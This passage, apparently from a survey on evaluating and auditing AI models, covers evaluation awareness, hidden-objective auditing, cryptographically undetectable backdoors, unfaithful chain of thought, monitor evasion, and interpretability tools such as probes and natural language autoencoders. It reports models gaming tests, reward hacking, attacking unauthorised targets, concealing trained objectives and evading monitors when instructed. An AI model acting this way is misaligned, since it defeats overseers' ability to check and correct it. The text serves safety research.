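Results for other models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction separating tests from real use changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors had none of these effects. The steering also made the model slightly less accurate on general tasks. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness of being tested did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models it steered. In one of them,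 a 49-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3, this may be because the model rarely treated the questions as a test, leaving little awareness to suppress. Strengthening awareness in that model lowered its self-preservation rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent.

### Test awareness in 2026 models

Evaluation awareness is now common enough to limit what developers can conclude from their tests. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios because the model recognised them as tests so often. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

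Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the first of these settings. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

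Counting such remarks doesn't show whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for cases where this awareness shaped a choice, and found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates the size of the effect on behaviour, or even its direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

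Telling a model that it is being tested is a simple way to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), placed Anthropic's models in an environment where they could cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt by telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
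|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This experiment doesn't change the activations, so it avoids the main objection to steering. But it took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The line may also work as a warning to behave well, which would reduce cheating even in a model whose behaviour didn't depend on whether the situation was a test.

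A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A grader that checks only the final answer would count these as successful searches.

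More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI used deployment simulation, described in the previous section, to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, so this awareness might have explained the difference. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That makes a real improvement more likely, although OpenAI could exclude only the tasks where a model had put its awareness into words.

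A model's awareness that it is being tested is a harder problem when the model doesn't state it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it may not stay readable as training continues. If it doesn't, fewer remarks about tests could mean that models are less aware of them or just that they write about them less.

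### Behaviour that depends on a missing condition

A model can pass a test without recognising it as one if its bad behaviour depends on an instruction, tool or phrase that the test leaves out. Two tests of Astra show how much a small difference can matter. In the first, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult or impossible cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target nearby that the models had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

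The UK government's AI Security Institute then simulated hard cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. A tester who always included that rule would have measured a rate 30 times lower than the rate for users who left it out.

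The whole environment was simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions, so the 12 per cent is no better an estimate of real behaviour than OpenAI's zero. The two results do show that a clean score in one scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a similar one.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

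The investigators in these tests knew which behaviour they were looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) studied whether teams could find an objective that nobody had described to them.

Researchers first trained a Claude model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws, but left some out of this training. The model exploited the omitted flaws too, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective.

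Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three that could use its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts through an API, did not find it.

The API team struggled because chocolate in an unsuitable recipe looks like an isolated quirk, and even many such quirks aren't enough to show what connects them. The connection was in the invented documents, which the other teams could search, and the model had learned not to explain itself when asked.

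The API condition had only one team, whose failure could have been partly bad luck. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more. The successful teams also used prompts, so output tests were useful to them, but they had internal evidence to help them interpret the replies.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A better team might have succeeded through the API, but in some cases no team could. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can give it a backdoor that no practical output test will find.

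The proof uses digital signatures, which software companies rely on to show that an update is genuine. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. In general terms, if f is the normal model, the altered model g works as follows:

g(x) = the attacker's choice, if x contains a valid signature

g(x) = f(x), for every other x

To find an input on which f and g differ, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can do this, and much of internet security depends on that assumption. The theorem is therefore that if signatures are secure, no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of distinguishing the two models by their outputs.

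Random testing has almost no chance of finding this backdoor. If one input in 2¹²⁸ contained a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion inputs per second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one. The rule of three still holds, because the failure rate on random inputs is close to zero. But an attacker with the key doesn't choose inputs at random and can trigger the backdoor every time.

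Someone who inspects the altered model may notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second result for certain simpler learning methods that rely on random numbers. An attacker who tampers only with those numbers can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights and all the training data.

That second result does not cover large language models, so it doesn't prove that white-box methods are useless on them. Neither theorem shows that any existing model has a backdoor, or that accidental faults are equally well hidden. Many attackers can't rewrite a model and can only slip altered examples into its training data, which is called poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from cryptographic attacks. It also cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues on removing backdoors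 without detecting them, which would let a defender clean a model while avoiding the impossible step of detection.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

Testers can also ask a model how it reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic paper, used attribution graphs to trace what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. The model gave the right answer, 95. The graph showed two main paths running in parallel:

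| Path | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A sum ending in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two partial results together determine the answer. Neither path carries a digit from one column to the next.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the graph shows a different one. The model probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used. It could imitate the many explanations of carrying in its training text, but it had to develop its own way of producing sums in a single step.

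The explanation is therefore unfaithful, but there is no reason to call it a lie. The example also covers only an explanation given after the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, those digits would have become part of its input and could have helped produce the result.

Hint experiments test whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer is faithful. Researchers ask a question with and without a misleading hint, such as a note recommending a wrong option. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to open-weight models that write their reasoning separately from the answer shown to the user.

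In 11.8 per cent of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged it in neither its reasoning nor its answer text. When a model did acknowledge the hint's influence in its reasoning, it left this out of the answer text 55.4 per cent of the time, so users who see only the answer miss far more. The figure was above 90 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120B, although some of Step-3.5-Flash's replies had been cut short.

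These rates mean that access to the reasoning is valuable, because it reveals many influences that are missing from the answer. They don't carry over directly to other situations, because a hint is easy to mention and the researchers who planted it know what to look for. It would be harder to notice that a reply had omitted an influence nobody had planted.

The same problem occurs in larger models. In one of OpenAI's tests, including a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning appeared to justify them on independent medical grounds. A reader would have no reason to doubt that reasoning without comparing many answers with and without the opinion.

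### Solving more without writing it down

Testers who read a model's written reasoning see only the steps it writes down, and newer models need to write down less. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their reasoning, and measured how hard the problems could be before a model failed half the time. It expresses difficulty as a length of time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and GPT-6 Astra reached 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

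Astra also writes less when it is free to reason. OpenAI tested how well a second model could monitor Astra and detect facts about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced it. Monitors that read only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra's reasoning was short or left out the evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

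Astra can control what its reasoning looks like, too. OpenAI asked models questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote a readable description of sunlight on a wooden desk, which had nothing to do with how it found the answer, and then answered the question correctly.

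OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond written reasoning.

### When a task requires written reasoning

The usual reply is that written reasoning remains informative when a model can't do the task without it. A model that needs several thousand tokens to solve a problem has to write intermediate results in the text so that later steps can use them. The addition example doesn't contradict this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two small numbers without written reasoning.

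OpenAI's results mostly support the reply. OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming task. It chose problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that written reasoning would be necessary. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide necessary reasoning in text about something else.

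The monitor in that experiment looked for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to spot than a biased judgement in otherwise relevant reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested the harder case in four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. In most earlier failures, the models could have done the task without writing out their reasoning, so the text might have been a justification added after they had reached an answer. This study used interventions to establish that the written reasoning was necessary, and monitoring still failed in some cases.

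A necessary step can therefore appear in the text even when a monitor can't interpret it. The reply holds best for long tasks where the monitor knows what kind of misconduct would appear in the reasoning. Such tasks also become fewer as models improve, because a problem that required written reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol may not require it from Astra.

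## Reading a model's internal activity

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them increasingly need evidence from the activations. Activations are unlabelled numbers, and researchers interpret them in three main ways. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into sentences. Decomposition methods are meant to divide the computation into parts a person can name.

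### Training a probe

A probe takes an activation and returns a score for one property. The simplest kind needs only averages. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates it with a three-neuron model. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and finds that the activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35). The researcher can then look for the direction of this vector in other activations.

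Researchers usually subtract the average for texts without the property, because the direction would otherwise include whatever all texts share. Suppose texts about other subjects average (0.2, 0, 0.35). The difference is w = (0.6, 0, 0), and the third neuron, which is equally active in both cases, drops out. The score of a new activation h is

score = w · h.

The average cat text scores 0.48 and the average other text 0.12, so a natural threshold is 0.30, halfway between them. A new activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.54 and raises an alarm, while (0.1, 0.7, 0.4) scores 0.06 and doesn't. Lowering the threshold would catch more cat texts but cause more false alarms.

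Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this method to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by taking a shortcut its developer didn't want. Goodfire, an interpretability company, took the direction from simple artificial code examples, then studied three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. Its definition is fairly broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory.

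To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a program that used an almost invisible signal to hide information it would need later. The probe's training examples contained only code, so these texts suggest that the direction represents cheating in general. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that a second model missed when it read the written reasoning.

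The same check shows how the probe could fail. The direction was highly active even though the model was only reading about cheating in those texts, so a user who asks for help with an essay on exam fraud might set off the alarm. "Models know" is also a strong description of the finding, which is that a certain signal accompanies the behaviour.

### Why a good probe can raise mostly false alarms

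How many of a probe's alarms are real depends on how common the behaviour is. If a probe detects a share d of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, and a share b of all replies are bad, then

share of alarms that are real = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b)).

Suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of bad replies and flags only 1 per cent of good ones. The table shows what would happen with a million replies.

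| Share of replies that are bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

The probe is equally accurate in every row. On benchmarks where models cheat at least half the time, as in Goodfire's study, nearly all its alarms would be correct. In ordinary traffic where one reply in 1,000 is bad, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. A developer who tested the probe on a balanced set of good and bad replies would greatly overestimate its usefulness in production.

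If one reply in 1,000 is bad, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1 per cent of good replies to about 0.1 per cent to make half the alarms real. Alternatively, the developer could send every flagged reply to a slower, more careful check. If this check confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, 855 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second model that also wrongly flags essays on cheating would help little.

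Probes suit the first stage because they take little extra compute. They need only one multiplication per activation, and the model has already computed the activations. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, and that using another language model to judge that much text is slow and expensive.

Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire has begun to use them in training. In one experiment, its researchers gave models mathematics puzzles along with a file of answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to penalise cheating, which Goodfire says sharply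 reduces it. Goodfire has so far tested this only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest systems.

A model trained against a probe could learn to cheat in a way that the probe doesn't detect, so a lower probe score would be poor evidence of less cheating. In the puzzle experiment, researchers can check directly whether the model opened the file, but many kinds of misconduct leave no such record.

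### Translating activations into sentences

A probe can find only what its makers thought of looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question in advance. An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with one activation inserted where a token's embedding would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
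2. The reconstructor receives only this description and has to produce the original activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one, training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The team reports the result as the share of variance explained, which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

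For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the NLA explains 70 per cent of the variance.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to read many pieces of text and describe what a language model would be processing at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor continued to learn from the results. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

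### Testing the descriptions

Nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare with the NLA's, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions indirectly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already contained "rabbit", which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, the researchers took four steps:

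1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor.
3. They subtracted one resulting activation from the other, which gave a steering vector.
4. They added this vector to the model's activation at the end of the first line and let it continue.

With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending lines with "rabbit" and most often ended them with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one changed the rhyme in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers knew which layer held the plan, but didn't change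 it at all in Opus 4.6.

A stronger test came from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The team guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, which would train the model to detect signs of the user's native language. It then found such examples in the training data. This confirmation doesn't depend on the NLA being right. The researchers doubt that they would have thought of the right question to test with a probe.

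NLA descriptions also contain false details. One description of the poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Descriptions of the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

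A reader can check an NLA's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but can't check its claims about the model's intentions this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to generate hypotheses and test the important ones with other methods. For example, when Opus 4.6 reported its own answer to a sum instead of a calculator tool's wrong one, they used an attribution graph to confirm that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool.

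### Why good reconstruction does not prove a faithful explanation

The reconstruction loss measures whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A description can contain that information without explaining what the model is doing.

A description of an activation could quote the prompt. A reconstructor given the whole prompt could in principle compute the activation exactly, but the reader would learn nothing new. The 500-token limit prevents descriptions from quoting long prompts in full, though they do sometimes repeat whole sentences.

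The two models could also develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a person can't see. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained still rose, so reconstruction doesn't require readable sentences. The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on such a code, because reconstruction became only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French.

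False claims may barely increase the NLA's loss. For example, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name of a particular Korean king as meaning only "Korean history", so naming the wrong king makes almost no difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

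Even an NLA that explains 80 per cent of the variance misses the other 20 per cent, and the loss weights differences by size rather than importance. Suppose that evidence of a hidden objective accounts for 1 per cent of the variance. An NLA that missed this evidence but described everything else equally well would still explain 79 per cent, and nobody would notice the omission from the score.

The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so its description of an activation could include plausible inferences that the original model never made. A probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum. Some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor, may also be in a form that the verbaliser can't put into words.

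### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, partly to look for evaluation awareness that the model hadn't stated. For the measurements in the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens at random from the model's replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. Another model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. Its judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

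Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never said that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website. Signs also appeared in 2 of 50 real transcripts from coding sessions inside Anthropic, but both conversations were about designing tests, so the natural language autoencoder had picked up their subject.

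Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4 per cent as a rough level of background noise. Measured awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's own text never mentioned a test. But the 4 per cent figure comes from only 2 out of 50 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent, so results only slightly above 5 per cent are weak evidence. Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions is positive also magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,200 were wrongly positive, and these errors were independent, about 4 per cent of transcripts would be flagged by mistake.

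The pattern across conditions is more convincing than any single percentage. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested increased measured awareness on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering the model away from that idea decreased it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, an exam question about an unknown chemical became a casual message from someone who had just made the chemical in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some differences were within noise.

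The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness than the model had openly stated. The statement was a small part of a very long reply, and few of the 50 random tokens were near it. Even tokens next to the statement often gave no sign of it. So although the percentages are useful for comparing tests, they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test.

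### Auditing with and without an NLA

NLAs have also had some success in the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, which the team with only API access failed in the original study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same hidden objective. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with an NLA, and in under 3 per cent with other interpretability tools instead.

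In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known flaws in reward models. The NLA was not trained on the invented documents about these flaws, but it started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on them.

An auditor with an NLA still succeeded only about 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, 20 independent runs would include at least one success 94 per cent of the time, but someone would then have to recognise a correct report among the 20. The NLA didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the model's strange habits. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't reveal the objective, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

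The comparison may also slightly favour the NLA. The researchers thought the grading rules from an earlier study gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports, then finalised them before grading the full set of runs.

NLAs need so much compute that they are limited to small samples for now. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, and many agents' transcripts are longer.

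### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and NLAs show what an activation contains at one point. To explain how the model computes its answer, researchers need units they can follow from layer to layer. Neurons, the individual units in the model's feed-forward parts, are poorly suited to this because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

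The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with two neurons and five concepts. Suppose the five directions are spaced 72° apart around a circle, with "dog" at 0°, "apple" at 72° and "heart" at 144°. The network reads a concept by taking the dot product of the neurons' activations with the concept's direction.

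| Active concepts | Score for "dog" | Score for "apple" | Score for "heart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| "Heart" | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| "Dog" and "heart" | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

When only one concept is active, it has the highest score. When "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network would detect "apple", which isn't there. This error matters little if concepts are rarely active. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that an active concept coincides with another. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, researchers have responded to superposition either by extracting the concepts from the mixture or by designing networks that are less prone to mixing them.

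A sparse autoencoder is the main tool for extracting them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list that is usually much longer than h. In a common version,

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training sets the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the numbers bᵢ. The last term of the loss penalises active features, so most features stay at zero for any given text. Researchers then name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

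Feature names have often overstated how closely the features match the concepts they are named after. Astral Codex Ten recounts how a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also got different lists of features from the same model, and practical uses such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, notes that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations well but consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity.

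In the NLA auditing study, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agent. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reward model flaws that explained the chocolate. Both the NLA and the sparse autoencoders were trained on general text that didn't include the invented documents, and a sparse autoencoder can only find features for things that appear often enough in its training data.

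Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had since moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which relied partly on simple differences between activations.

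Other researchers have continued to develop the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

### The dispute over single neurons

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort had been unnecessary. He claimed that most neurons in modern networks already have one main meaning, and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce.

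Cammarata re-examined the cat and car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. This explanation makes predictions that "cats and cars" doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds new meanings related to its old ones as it learns. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" in both.

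One researcher blames poor architecture and weak tools for the neurons that nobody could interpret in the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable at first, but 99 to 100 per cent were after later improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts each neuron as two "poles", because positive and negative activations can mean different things. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

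Many readers compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in GPT-2 XL in 2023. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This is a fairer comparison with the 1.7 per cent, and still a very large increase. Better AI tools explain some of the increase, and a looser definition of a single meaning may also contribute.

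Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as compactly using neurons as using the features of a sparse autoencoder. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a certain city, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

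A technical companion paper from Goodfire followed in November. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the Goodfire paper's three arguments: models need few active neurons at a time, most neurons fire in one kind of context for one reason, and automatically written descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons fire. To support the first argument, Goodfire kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each token in a Qwen3.6 model and set the others to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.

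That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Both figures are well above the 7.8 per cent in Goodfire's paper. However, the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold, so a larger model may need a smaller share of its neurons and still be harder to understand.

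Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much this definition matters. Its method splits the texts that activate a neuron into groups, such as causation and the use of prepositions, and explains each group separately. Someone looking for a common theme might give the same neuron one broad label. A reasonable way to choose is to test which description better predicts the neuron's response to new texts, including weak responses.

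Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear label. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could have a dangerous function when combined with one for something as harmless as socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Cammarata expects the work to become easier because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, but he calls the prospect of understanding whole networks this way highly speculative.

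Other critics were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent don't contradict each other, because labelling each neuron doesn't explain what the neurons do together, much as a dictionary can define every word in a contract without explaining what the contract commits anyone to.

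The essay's evidence makes a good case for studying neurons directly before training a second network to replace them. It is much weaker evidence that researchers could find a hidden objective, because a rare and dangerous behaviour may depend on unusual prompts or on the small share of neurons that nobody has explained. testingthewaters also argues that the choice of test prompts matters, since people want interpretability largely to predict behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

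### From full explanation to monitoring

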